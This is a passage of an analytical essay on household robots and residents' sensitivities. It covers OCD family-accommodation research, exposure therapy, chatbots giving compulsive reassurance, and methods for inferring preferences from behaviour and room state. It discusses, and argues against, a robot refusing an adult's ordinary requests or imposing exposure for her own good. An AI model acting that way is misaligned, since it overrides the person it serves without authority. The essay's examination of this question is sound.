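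Clinicians do not usually claim that relatives cause OCD. *Pediatric obsessive–compulsive disorder as a developmental disorder of cognitive–emotional control* (2026) describes a loop in which a child's anxiety shapes what the parent does, and the parent's help makes the child more dependent on that help. Many relatives go along with the symptoms against their own judgement. Kuru and colleagues cite research in which more than 80% of relatives thought the obsessions and compulsions were illogical, and 66% did not believe that going along with them would improve the symptoms.

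A robot that never moves the ornament would be removing a trigger, and one that always straightens it would be performing the compulsion for her. It could accommodate her in other ways too. For *The Relationship Between Family Accommodation and Anxiety Sensitivity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Tulacı and İzci Kasal (2023) asked 81 Turkish outpatients how often in the past week a relative had accommodated them in each of 19 ways. The table lists five of these, each with an invented equivalent for a robot.

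| What the relative did | At least once that week | Every day | What a robot might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave reassurance about an obsession | 81.5% | 22.2% | Confirm that the ornament hasn't moved |
| Waited for a compulsion to finish | 64.2% | 17.3% | Stop cleaning while she checks the shelf |
| Helped the patient avoid something | 56.8% | 6.2% | Never touch the ornament |
| Took part in a compulsion | 44.4% | 9.9% | Straighten the shelf for her |
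| Provided things needed for a compulsion | 40.7% | 1.2% | Fetch a ruler |

Few relatives did any of these things every day. Perhaps they had no occasion to, but relatives also get tired, go out and lose patience. A robot could do all five whenever the resident wanted, day or night.

### Exposure and response prevention

The usual psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, has the person meet a trigger on purpose and then refrain from the compulsion, instead of relieving the distress right away. It is generally part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and behaviour.

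*An Evaluation of Family-Based Treatment for OCD in Japan* (Kobayashi, Kanie and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme of 16 weekly sessions, eight of which include time with a relative. A similar treatment might be applied to the ornament as follows.

1. The resident keeps a record of what upsets her and what she does about it.
2. She and the therapist rank the situations by how anxious they make her. A slightly turned ornament might come near the bottom of the list, and an ornament in another room near the top.
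3. She starts near the bottom, by turning the ornament a little and leaving it.
4. She puts up with the discomfort without turning the ornament back, checking it repeatedly or asking someone else to fix it.
5. She practises at home until she can manage that step, then moves up the list.
6. Her relative learns how to encourage her without doing the compulsion for her, and they agree what to do if the symptoms return.

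Pagsberg, Lønfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Family-based cognitive behavioral therapy versus family-based psychoeducation and relaxation training*, describe the aim as tolerating anxiety, reducing it, or both. The distinction matters because someone who expects bad luck can leave the ornament crooked and see whether any comes, but the resident who only senses that the shelf is wrong has no prediction to test. She would have to get used to the feeling or learn that she can live with it.

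The treatment is unpleasant, and *Intensive cognitive behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of patients who have standard CBT do not fully respond. So we need some way to compare the distress of treatment with the distress it might prevent.

Suppose that a displaced ornament causes the resident 9 units of distress, as in the dusting example, and she practises tolerating this 20 times. The first practice causes 9 units, and each later one causes 80% as much as the one before. The total is about 44 units, and by the end a displaced ornament causes her only about 0.1. An accommodating robot would have spared her the 44 units, but she would still suffer 9 whenever a visitor or the cat moved the ornament. The treatment is therefore worthwhile if she would otherwise face more than about five such accidents. If it has only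 a 50% chance of working, and every practice causes the full 9 units when it doesn't, the number rises to about 25.

These numbers are invented, and a therapist would begin with something milder and stop if it wasn't helping. But if the ornament were her only trouble, a robot that could guarantee it never moved might be better for her than treatment. The clinical argument therefore depends on harms that this calculation leaves out. She may spend hours checking a shelf that nobody has touched, her symptoms may spread to the towels, or she may be unable to stay anywhere without the robot. So we need to know whether accommodation makes OCD worse overall.

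### Accommodation and the severity of OCD

Almost every family accommodates to some degree. In Tulacı and İzci Kasal's sample, 77 of the 81 patients (95.1%) had a relative who had done at least one of the 19 things in the past week, as did all 92 patients in Kuru and colleagues' sample. A single reassuring remark would be enough to count. Fewer patients, 31 of the 81, reported daily accommodation.

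People with more severe OCD also tend to receive more accommodation. Palardy and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of adults, and 16 of them found this link. The exception studied hoarding and used a different questionnaire. A later meta-analysis, *Family accommodation in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, combined 108 studies of 8,928 people with OCD and found a correlation of 0.42, the same as an earlier meta-analysis of 41 studies. A correlation of that size means that accommodation and severity share about 18% of their variation.

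The link is not clear in every sample. Pontillo and colleagues compared 36 young people whose parents accommodated a lot with 15 whose parents accommodated less. The first group had a higher average severity score (21.9 against 17.4 on a 40-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant, and a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. The first group did function significantly worse, although the gap was under four points on a 100-point scale.

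None of this shows what causes what. A husband may do more for his wife because her symptoms are severe, or her symptoms may be severe partly because he does so much. A third factor could also affect both. Tulacı and İzci Kasal found more accommodation among patients who feared the effects of anxiety itself, even after allowing for the severity of their OCD. Some studies in Palardy and colleagues' review used accommodation to predict severity, and others did the reverse. Both can succeed because a correlation is the same in either direction.

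A better test is whether patients improve less when their families accommodate more at the start of treatment. *Closing the Gap for Children with OCD* cites several studies of young people where this happened. But in the meta-analysis of 108 studies, accommodation at the start had almost no relationship with how much people improved (an effect of −0.03). The clinical view could still be right, because a treatment that reduces accommodation might also remove its effect on recovery. Still, the result weakens the common claim that high family accommodation predicts a poor outcome.

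The same meta-analysis found that accommodation fell after individual CBT as well as after family CBT. Some therapists may have told patients in individual CBT to stop asking relatives for help. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that relatives do less when the patient needs less, which would mean that severity causes at least part of the accommodation.

There is also less evidence about distress over ornaments than about distress over germs. When Kuru and colleagues tested four types of symptom together, including symmetry, only contamination symptoms predicted how much relatives accommodated. This may be because washing affects the rest of the household more than a carefully arranged shelf does.

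### Trials that changed what relatives do

To settle whether accommodation worsens symptoms or worse symptoms lead to more accommodation, researchers would have to reduce accommodation, change nothing else, and see whether the symptoms improve. Most trials change several things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of accommodation.

Pagsberg and colleagues randomly assigned 130 Danish patients aged 8 to 17 to one of two family treatments, each with 14 sessions over 16 weeks. One combined exposure and response prevention with coaching to help parents accommodate less. The other taught relaxation. At the end, the average severity score was 15.9 in the exposure group and 19.9 in the relaxation group. After adjustment, the difference was 3.89 points (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 6.83), just under the 4 points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile difference. In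 the exposure group, 46.9% of patients improved by at least 30%, compared with 25.8% in the relaxation group. Accommodation also fell more in the exposure group.

In the trial, the exposure group did not report more negative effects than the relaxation group, which gives some reassurance about the distress of treatment. But quality of life did not differ between the groups, and among patients who completed treatment, the difference in severity was smaller and no longer significant. The exposure group received both exposure and the coaching on accommodation, so we can't tell how much the coaching contributed.

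The evidence for adults has the same problem. Kobayashi and colleagues assigned 18 patients, each with one relative, either to their programme plus usual care or to usual care alone. The programme group had much less severe symptoms afterwards. The standardised effect, which is the difference divided by the typical spread of scores, was 1.58, and researchers often call 0.8 large. Five of the nine patients in that group responded to treatment. The study had so few patients that the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the comparison group had no equivalent therapy.

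Kobayashi and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, Thompson-Hollands, Edson and Tompson's *Family Involvement in the Psychological Treatment of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2014), which found effect sizes of 1.68 for symptoms and 0.98 for functioning. Those figures are for treatments that include the family, and such treatments generally do much more than reduce accommodation.

Johanna Thompson-Hollands later came closer to isolating the effect of accommodation in *A randomized controlled trial of a brief family intervention to reduce accommodation* (2015). The intervention added just two sessions for relatives to the patients' own treatment. Kobayashi and colleagues report that patients whose relatives took part had a significant reduction in symptoms. According to Kuru and colleagues, changes in accommodation explained an important part of the later variation in symptoms. The clinical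 view predicts this order of events, though something else could have caused both changes.

The clearest test so far, *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues, 2019), compared CBT for anxious children with SPACE, a programme in which the therapist works only with the parents. Parents learn to accommodate their child's anxiety less and to respond supportively. Each treatment had 12 sessions, and children did about as well with either one. If children improve when only their parents have had sessions, the parents' behaviour probably matters.

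Even so, SPACE does more than reduce accommodation. It also teaches parents to acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope. According to Open Minds' *Entirely Parent-Based Treatment As Effective As Individual CBT For Youth Anxiety Disorder*, accommodation fell more with SPACE than with CBT, but the children did not recover more often. *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* (2026) notes that adding parent training to an anxious child's CBT has not improved short-term results.

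We also don't know how long the change in families lasts. Zhu and colleagues combined four trials of intensive CBT, with 165 participants, and found that families in the treatment groups accommodated less at the end of treatment than those in the comparison groups (an effect of 0.76). Only two trials measured accommodation again later, and by then the difference was not significant. Zhu and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence at the end of treatment as very low.

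These trials give decent support for having a robot help with a treatment that a person has chosen, but much less for having it refuse to help someone who is not in treatment. In every trial, therapists explained the reasons for the change and guided somebody through it.

### "Reassurance Robots"

Machines already accommodate people with OCD, though so far mostly by talking. Barkhuff calls a chatbot a "Reassurance Robot" when it gives reassurance, hears confessions or makes decisions as part of someone's compulsion. She read 100 posts mentioning AI on a Reddit forum about OCD. Thirty-one described compulsions that involved AI, 35 described obsessions about it, and 38 were about something else. Some posts fell into more than one group.

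Several people had turned to a chatbot to avoid bothering others. One wrote that their friends probably thought they were better because they had stopped asking questions, but they were now asking ChatGPT instead. Another found a chatbot harder to give up than a search engine because it would respond to the exact details of a worry. A friend who has answered the same question six times may become concerned or irritated, and the person can realize from either reaction that something is wrong. If the person asks a chatbot instead, the friend has no chance to notice.

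This is weak evidence about how common or harmful the problem is. Barkhuff coded the posts alone, and the sample was not random because she took the posts that the search ranked as most relevant. People who are content with a chatbot's reassurance may have little reason to post, although a few did write in its favour. Barkhuff gives January 2025 as the collection date, but seven of the posts are from 2026, so January 2026 would fit. She didn't measure anyone's symptoms over time. Her claim that chatbots are likely to make OCD worse draws mainly on the research about families, which leaves cause and effect uncertain.

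Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer a question that someone asks repeatedly, or pause a conversation that has lasted for hours. A household robot would need to be careful about declining to answer, because people repeat questions for different reasons. The resident with OCD may ask five times whether the ornament has moved because each answer relieves her for only a few minutes, while the resident with dementia may ask five times where it is because she has forgotten the answer. If the robot stopped answering both of them, it might help the first but would leave the second disoriented.

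### Sensitivities that relief does not maintain

The clinical argument applies only where relief strengthens the sensitivity. We can test this by asking whether the person would be less affected in future if they met the trigger repeatedly and did nothing about it. That may well be true of a compulsion, but many other sensitivities would not weaken this way, and protecting the person then does not make the sensitivity worse.

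If the robot moves the blind resident's landmark every week, she has to find it again each time, and practice won't make it reliable. Keeping her things in place doesn't feed a disorder, because she doesn't have one. Similarly, keeping peanuts away from someone with a severe allergy does not make the allergy a compulsion. Doctors do treat some allergies with small, controlled doses, but a robot that leaves peanuts out is not carrying out that medical procedure. The resident with dementia may not remember one move well enough to be better prepared for the next.

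The word "accommodation" can obscure this difference. In disability law, it usually means an adjustment that an employer or landlord ought to make, such as a ramp, while in the OCD literature it means behavior by relatives that therapists often want to reduce. A designer who read only about OCD might conclude that robots should avoid accommodating people, which would harm the blind resident.

It is harder to say whether relieving distress would harm the autistic resident. Clinicians have extended the idea of accommodation to autistic young people who also have anxiety or obsessive-compulsive symptoms. *A Systematic Review of Therapeutic Process Factors in Mental Health Treatment* describes three studies that measured accommodation in this group, and gives changing routines to avoid anxiety as an example. In the only study that related accommodation to treatment results, families of young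 people who responded to CBT accommodated less often than families of those who did not.

Autistic writers often start from a different premise. In the 1993 essay *Don't Mourn for Us*, Jim Sinclair argued that autism is a way of being, inseparable from the person. On that view, a wish for sameness need not be a symptom to reduce. A predictable room may free the resident to think about other things, and training him to hide his discomfort would not remove it.

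Both accounts could apply to the same man. In Pagsberg and colleagues' trial, 16 of the 130 young people with OCD also had a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism. An autistic resident might value his unchanging shelf and hate the hour he spends checking the front door. The robot cannot tell from either diagnosis which of these he would like help to change.

People with OCD also have ordinary preferences. The resident may want her grandmother's ornament by the window because she likes to see it there. Needing the robot to confirm the ornament's position again and again, or asking for more precision each month, would suggest a compulsion instead. But she and a clinician should judge that, because a robot that treated every firm request as a symptom would be very hard to live with.

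### Treatment imposed by a machine

Even if the robot is right that the resident has a compulsion and that giving in to it will harm her, that alone doesn't entitle the robot to refuse to put the ornament back. Withholding relief to change someone's disorder is a form of treatment, and adults can normally refuse treatment, even when it would do them good.

Relatives may stop accommodating to protect their own wellbeing, a reason the robot lacks. Pontillo and colleagues found more psychological distress among parents who accommodated a lot. A husband may refuse to check the shelf for the tenth time because he is exhausted and wants his evening back, and he can say so without claiming to be his wife's therapist. If the robot refuses for her own good, she is entitled to ask who gave it the authority to decide that.

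Imposed exposure also makes little sense by the clinicians' own theory. If the robot moves the ornament against her wishes, she will probably put it back and feel relief, which repeats the OCD cycle of distress, compulsion and relief. This is exposure without response prevention. Response prevention depends on her deciding to leave the ornament where it is, since nobody should build a robot that stops her by force.

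The robot may well also be wrong about who has OCD. In the World Mental Health surveys, most people with ordering symptoms had never had OCD, so a robot that resisted every request about order would be treating many people for a disorder they don't have. People who do have OCD are usually not receiving any treatment, so the robot would be denying them relief while they still had no therapist.

Parents in the SPACE programme act without the child's agreement. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2025) explains that the child never meets the therapist and learns of the plan in a letter from the parents. That may be acceptable for parents, who have to make many decisions for a child, but a machine has no such authority over the adult who owns it.

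A clinician could object that the compliant robot isn't neutral either, because the resident never agreed to let a machine strengthen her compulsion and may not know that it could. This is a good objection, but it is a better reason to inform her than to have the robot refuse her requests. The maker could warn every buyer in the instructions that constant reassurance and rearranging can make some people's anxiety worse. The resident would then have the warning without the robot having to guess anything about her.

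### A plan agreed in advance

A resident who wants to be free of the compulsion can ask for the robot's help. In Kobayashi and colleagues' programme, the patient and relative work out together which kinds of accommodation are happening and how the relative should respond. In the last joint session they draw up a family contract. In SPACE, parents tackle one accommodation at a time, following a detailed plan. A resident and her clinician could write something similar for a robot:

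- When it dusts on Tuesdays, the robot turns the blue ornament slightly and leaves everything else exactly in place.
- If she asks the robot to turn it back, it reminds her of the plan and waits ten minutes. If she still wants it turned back, the robot does so.
- She can suspend the plan on any day without giving a reason.
- She and the clinician review it every month and decide whether to try something harder.

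In Weld and Etzioni's terms, the plan lifts a dont-disturb constraint from one object for a limited purpose. The rest of the shelf stays protected, so she can predict what will happen. The robot may have an advantage over a tired husband, because it can turn the ornament by the same small amount each week and never do it out of anger. But relatives carried out the accommodation plans in these trials, and it is unknown whether a robot could do it as well.

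The ten-minute wait is the most delicate part because her two requests conflict. At the start of the month, when she was calm, she asked the robot not to give in at once. On Tuesday, in distress, she tells it to put the ornament back. Obeying immediately may help her perform the compulsion she wanted to resist, but never obeying would deny her the right to change her mind. A short delay that she chose herself respects both requests to some extent, and she could shorten it to two minutes or remove it.

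The power that the delay gives the robot depends on the resident's mobility as well as her wishes. If she can walk to the shelf, she can turn the ornament back whenever she likes, and the robot has only declined to do it for her. But the robot controls whether the ornament moves at all if she can't leave her bed, so her plan should then have a shorter delay or a person she can call.

Most people with OCD will not have a clinician to write a plan with. For them, the robot can leave the ornament where they want it and answer honestly if they ask whether it has moved. It does not need to volunteer every morning that the shelf is unchanged.

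## Whether a robot can learn a person's sensitivities from behaviour

To leave the ornament where the resident wants it, a robot has to know that she cares where it stands. She may never think to mention it, and asking her about it could upset her. But if the ornament is moved, she will probably put it back, and seeing her do so gives the robot some evidence that she cares.

### Treating behaviour as a choice

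Researchers in machine learning have developed many ways to infer what people value from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring many of them under one model, in which a person's behaviour is a choice from a set of options. People choose better options more often, but not always. The probability that someone chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

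where r(c) is how good the option is for that person, and the sum runs over every option c′ that was open to them. The number β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best.

Suppose a resident finds the ornament out of place and can either put it back or leave it. For a sensitive resident, putting it back is 1.4 units better than leaving it, after subtracting the effort. For most people it is 2.2 units worse, because they get nothing for the effort. With β = 1, the sensitive resident puts it back at once with probability 0.8, and anyone else with probability 0.1.

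The robot can now run the inference backwards with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It starts with a 0.05 chance that a new resident is sensitive, close to the share of adults with ordering symptoms in the World Mental Health surveys. If the resident puts the ornament back, the chance becomes

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30.

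In a thousand homes, say 50 have a sensitive resident, and 40 of those residents put the ornament back. Residents in 95 of the other 950 homes also put it back, perhaps because they were passing and like a tidy shelf. So only 40 of the 135 people who put it back are sensitive.

| Times in a row that the resident puts it back | Chance that the resident is sensitive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
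| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.96 |

### What the lesson costs

The robot gets this evidence only after it has moved the ornament and caused the distress it was supposed to prevent. In the dusting example, the sensitive resident loses 9 units each time the robot displaces an ornament, so she has lost 18 by the time it is 77% sure that she is sensitive.

The first move does an average of 0.45 units of harm across strangers, and asking first is worthwhile only if its downside is no greater than that.

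If dusting always displaces the ornament, moving it is worthwhile only while the chance that the resident is sensitive is below 0.1. The robot should therefore stop moving it as soon as someone puts it back, even if it is not yet sure. Most sensitive residents would then have only one bad afternoon. But one in five does not put the ornament back right away the first time, perhaps because she is out or ill. The robot's estimate of the chance that she is sensitive then drops to about 0.01. Even if she puts the ornament back the next week, the estimate rises only to about 0.09, so the robot moves it a third time and she loses at least 27 units.

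Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot usually has to guess which options a person had, and may guess wrongly. A resident who can't leave her bed did not choose to leave the ornament crooked. The resident with dementia may not have found it. A resident who is practising exposure and response prevention may leave it crooked on purpose while feeling dreadful. In each case, a robot that assumed the resident had chosen freely would conclude that she doesn't mind, and would move the ornament with more confidence next time.

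Some evidence comes before the robot does any harm. Jeon and colleagues point out that people also reveal what they want when they push a robot away or switch it off. Someone who switches it off prefers that it stop rather than do whatever it was about to do. If the resident stops the arm on its way to the shelf, the robot learns about the ornament before touching it. She has to be in the room to do this, though, and a home robot does much of its dusting when nobody is watching.

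### Frequent behaviour and severe harm

A robot could learn little about how much the resident suffers, even from a perfect record of what she puts back. Under the model, someone who gains 9 units by putting the ornament back will do so 99.99% of the time, and someone who gains 30 will do so practically always. A robot that counts how often each person puts it back can't tell them apart.

To tell them apart, the robot would have to see whether they put the ornament back when doing so is hard. Suppose one resident has a bad hip and the shelf is upstairs, so the trip carries a penalty of 10 units. If she gained 9 units from returning the ornament, she would go about 27% of the time, and if she gained 30, she would almost always go. Nobody should set up that test on purpose. Another difficulty is that the formula contains only the product of β and r, so a mild preference in a very consistent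 person predicts exactly the same behaviour as a strong preference in an erratic one.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports experiments in which people inferred an imaginary agent's preferences from its behaviour. They considered how the agent planned, and did not simply conclude that it valued a donut shop most because it went there most often. The results gave little support to a model that equates the most frequent choice with the most valued one.

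A compulsion can make behaviour a poor guide to what a person wants. A resident may straighten an ornament ten times a day while wanting to stop more than she cares where it sits. A simple model would treat each straightening as strong evidence that she cares about the ornament's position. A better model could allow for compulsions, but her behaviour would often fit both explanations, so the robot would need her to say which was right.

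### Reading a home as it stands

A robot might learn without moving anything, from the way people have arranged the house in the years before it arrived. Jeon and colleagues note, for example, that if there is a neat row of shoes by the door, somebody took the trouble to line them up.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. The vase is intact, although she has been walking around the room. If she didn't care about vases, she might well have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does care. It can't infer much about whether she minds walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

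The method works as follows.

1. A designer lists features of the world, such as the number of broken vases. The robot assumes that Alice gives each feature a weight, and it has to find the weights, which the paper calls θ.
2. The robot assumes that Alice acted for T steps before it arrived, choosing better actions more often.
3. For any given set of weights, it considers every history that could have ended in the state it now sees, s₀, and adds up their probabilities: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ).
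4. It looks for the weights that make the present state most likely.
5. It combines those weights with the instruction it received, so that it goes to the door and avoids the vase.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated grid worlds. A robot using it spared the vase, and inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. They compared it with a robot that lost points for any change from how it had found things. That penalty goes badly wrong when applied to things that are supposed to move. In a room with a toy train running round a track, the second robot broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place.

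The result was reversed in another room, where the algorithm walked the robot through the vase and the robot that avoided all changes left it alone. The vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. The algorithm did better when it was unsure where Alice had started, because in some of the histories it then considered, she passed close to the vase.

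If somebody lifts the ornament every week to dust and always returns it to the same spot, its position is good evidence that they care where it stands. An ornament that nobody touches is like the faraway vase, since it would be there whether or not anyone cared. A resident who lives alone and can't bear to have it moved may never have needed to do anything to keep it there.

Still, a robot can sometimes learn as much from looking at a shelf as from an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of sensitive residents space their ornaments exactly evenly and only 5% of other people do. That ratio is eight to one, the same as for putting the ornament back. Seeing an evenly spaced shelf would therefore raise the probability that the resident is sensitive from 0.05 to 0.30, without anyone being upset first. This is a good reason for the robot to leave the shelf alone until the resident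 has said what she wants. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could tell Alice when her instruction conflicts with what it has inferred, and ask her about it.

They describe their assumptions as unrealistic. The robot has to know in advance how every action changes the world, and a person has to write the list of features. If the list includes broken vases but not the distance between the ornament and the clock, the robot can't learn that the distance matters. The robot also has to estimate how long Alice has been at work. When it assumed too short a time, its results got worse. Assuming too long a time is the safer mistake near an ornament, because the robot was still good at inferring what to avoid, though less good at inferring what jobs to do.

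*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced some of the hand-written parts with learned ones. Its algorithm starts from the state it observes and simulates backwards in time. In tests on simulated moving bodies, including a cheetah, it recovered fairly good performance from a small number of observed states. The tests did not cover anything like the arrangement of objects on a mantelpiece, and the method still needs a simulator of the robot's surroundings.

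### Learning from how other people tidy

Roboticists have spent more than a decade on the related problem of where a robot should put things. Much of their work uses information about other people to fill gaps in a robot's information about one person.

Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, borrowed a technique that shops use to recommend products. They asked 1,284 people whether they would keep pairs of groceries on the same shelf, and collected 37,597 answers about 179 pairs. Each answer was no (0), maybe (0.5) or yes (1). Their prediction for a pair i and a person j is

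r = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

where μ is the average answer, bᵢ is how much people in general like that pair together, and bⱼ is how readily this person says yes. The last term measures how well the pair suits the person's taste, which the system learns from people who gave similar answers.

With 20 answers from a new person, the system scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how often its predictions were right with how many of the true cases it found. Using the average answer for everyone scored 0.45. Most of the gain came from avoiding small errors. Personalisation barely reduced the mistakes that matter most to a sensitive resident, which are predicting a yes for a no or the reverse. With 12 answers, the system made these mistakes in 2.49% of cases, compared with 2.62% when using the average.

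Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, predicted the exact position where a person would put an object, instead of the shelf. They had 75 people arrange simulated scenes, trained a neural network on the arrangements from 67 of them and tested it on those from the other eight. The network compresses each person's arrangement into a few numbers that represent their taste, and it picked up, among other things, whether they were left-handed. When adding a missing item to a dining table, it was off by 2.58 cm on average, compared with 10.40 cm when using the average position across other people.

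That is impressive, but the robot in our example moved the ornament only five centimetres. For cups, the network's average error was 5.72 cm.

Kapelyukh and Johns also had the network recreate arrangements that people had made themselves. On average, the eight test users rated its versions 8.76 out of 10 for tidiness and their own originals 8.51. Kapelyukh and Johns explain that people place things a little inaccurately, and the network corrects this "noise" using what it has learned about other people. Most people would probably welcome the correction. But if someone had turned the cup handle slightly to the left because it felt right there, the correction would remove the one detail she cared about.

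TidyBot, a 2023 system, instead uses a large language model to summarise a person's examples as rules, according to *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2026). A written rule has an advantage over a list of numbers because the resident can read it and say if it is wrong.

### Four reasons for putting things somewhere

Fashae and colleagues wanted to explain arrangements as well as predict them. They proposed four reasons for putting a thing in a particular place: it fits the space well (spatial practicality), it is easy to reach in the person's daily routine (habitual convenience), it belongs with the things around it (semantic coherence), or most people would expect to find it there (commonsense appropriateness).

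In an online study, 63 adults dragged objects to places in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. In each room they arranged one set from scratch and rearranged another. They then rated how satisfied they were and how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I had a clear spot in mind for each item."

The answers fell into four groups that broadly matched the four reasons and accounted for 61% of the variation. People who scored one standard deviation higher on spatial practicality, a typical amount of variation between scores, had roughly three times the odds of giving a higher satisfaction rating. The increase was about the same for semantic coherence and smaller for habitual convenience. Commonsense appropriateness had no statistically significant association with satisfaction.

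People differed a great deal in where they put the same things. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average similarity between two people's arrangements was 0.27. Similarity was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22). A robot that relied on what most people do would therefore be less reliable in the living room, where it is more likely to find ornaments, which are probably among the objects that mean most to their owners.

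Fashae and colleagues then gave a planning program the weights that people attached to the four reasons. They tested it on four participants chosen to show different patterns. For the two participants in the kitchen, the program put 90% and 80% of the objects where the person had put them. For the two in the living room, it matched 60% and 40%. Four people are too few to show how well the program would work in general, and some of its mistakes were strange, such as twice putting a throw pillow in a decorative bowl.

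The planner scored a success if it put an object on the same surface or in the same cupboard that the person had chosen, so an ornament that moved five centimetres along the shelf would count as correctly placed. None of the 12 statements is about how upset a person would be if something were in the wrong place. The satisfaction ratings come closest, but people were rating pictures of rooms they didn't live in. A robot could learn from this study why someone keeps mugs by the kettle, but not whether a misplaced mug would upset them.

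### When personal information helps

A robot doesn't need to use what it knows about a person for every object. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule about when it should. Their system, PerSim, helps a robot find misplaced objects, rather than decide where to put them.

In a survey for PerSim, 200 adults said where they keep 15 common objects and rated how fixed each object's place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). They also completed a short personality questionnaire. The researchers trained a language model on these answers and used it to generate two weeks of daily life for simulated residents with different personalities. PerSim then learned from this simulated data.

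PerSim makes two guesses about the room an object is in. One uses what people in general do, and the other uses the resident's personality. It mixes them according to the object's average fixedness, ρ. The weight on the personal guess is

α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. A toothbrush has a fixed place in most homes, so PerSim ignores personality. A phone or a notebook can be anywhere, so it relies on the personal guess. At ρ = 4.05, the two guesses count equally.

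In simulated homes, this mixture reduced search effort by 7.8% compared with the general guess alone. Search effort was the number of rooms the robot visited plus a penalty for useless clues inside the right room. The reduction was 12.0% for objects whose place varies and 3.7% for objects with a fixed place.

People, however, usually preferred the general guess. When participants compared the two kinds of guess without knowing which was which, they chose the personal one in 36.3% of cases for the variable objects and 28.4% for the fixed ones, excluding ties. Personal information helped more where habits vary, and Li and colleagues say their claim is about that difference. They also say that what people generally do captures a lot of real regularity.

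A robot that used this rule to avoid upsetting people would often observe the wrong objects, because PerSim averages each object's fixedness across people, and sensitivities show up where one resident departs from the average. Most people leave a notebook lying around, so PerSim would estimate a resident's notebook habits from five personality traits, even if she always keeps hers parallel to the edge of the desk. A better signal might be how much more strictly she keeps an object in its place than most people do, which the robot could work out by looking at her desk over a few weeks.

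Mistakes also have different consequences. If PerSim is wrong about the notebook, the robot walks to another room, but a tidying robot's mistake may leave the resident unable to work until she has fixed it.

### Rare people and hidden causes

People with severe sensitivities are rare, so samples of this size include very few of them. The table shows how many we would expect if participants resembled the adults in the World Mental Health surveys. Of those adults, 5.3% had ordering symptoms, and we calculated from the survey's figures that about 0.08% had severe OCD in the past year.

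| Study | Participants | Expected with ordering symptoms | Expected with severe OCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdo and colleagues | 1,284 | 68 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | 200 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Kapelyukh and Johns | 75 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Fashae and colleagues | 63 | 3 | 0.05 |

When a system learns by reducing its average error, being right about one person in 1,284 makes almost no difference to that error. The system also has few similar people to learn from. There is about a 65% chance that none of the eight people who tested Kapelyukh and Johns's network had any ordering symptoms.

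Fashae and colleagues report their participants' ages but no diagnoses. Li and colleagues measured personality, but their model leaves out accessibility needs, which they list as an influence on behaviour. Kapelyukh and Johns describe their test users only as men and women who were mostly not roboticists. These studies therefore don't show whether the methods would work for the residents whom a robot's mistakes could harm most. Researchers could test this by recruiting people with OCD, autistic people and blind people.

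More data would not always help, because different sensitivities can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the robot is certain that a resident either is blind or has OCD, and that in both cases she would put the ornament back with probability 0.8. Each time she does so, the robot multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.8/0.8, which is 1, so watching her do it a hundred times would leave the odds unchanged.

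The robot should leave the ornament alone whether the resident is blind or has OCD. The cause matters after an accident, because a blind resident may need to hear where the ornament is now, while a resident with OCD may be better off not hearing. Other behaviour could distinguish the two. A blind resident might reach for her glasses case and miss it, while a resident with OCD might keep adjusting the ornament after it was back in place. But to notice either, the robot would have to watch her much more closely, and it would end up guessing at a diagnosis.

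## How much a robot should know about a person

To tell whether a resident is blind or has OCD, a robot would have to watch her closely, and it would see a lot that has nothing to do with dusting, such as when she gets up and who visits her. A robot that knows too little about her may hurt her without detecting the harm. But even if a detailed profile stops the robot from misplacing her ornaments, the profile itself may wrong or endanger her.

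Most tests of either danger have used chatbots, which increasingly remember their users.

### Advice that is safe for most people

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which tests whether a language model takes account of who is asking. A response is "user-specific unsafe" if it is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. Most people who ask how long a person can go without eating are only curious, but someone with anorexia might treat the answer as a target.

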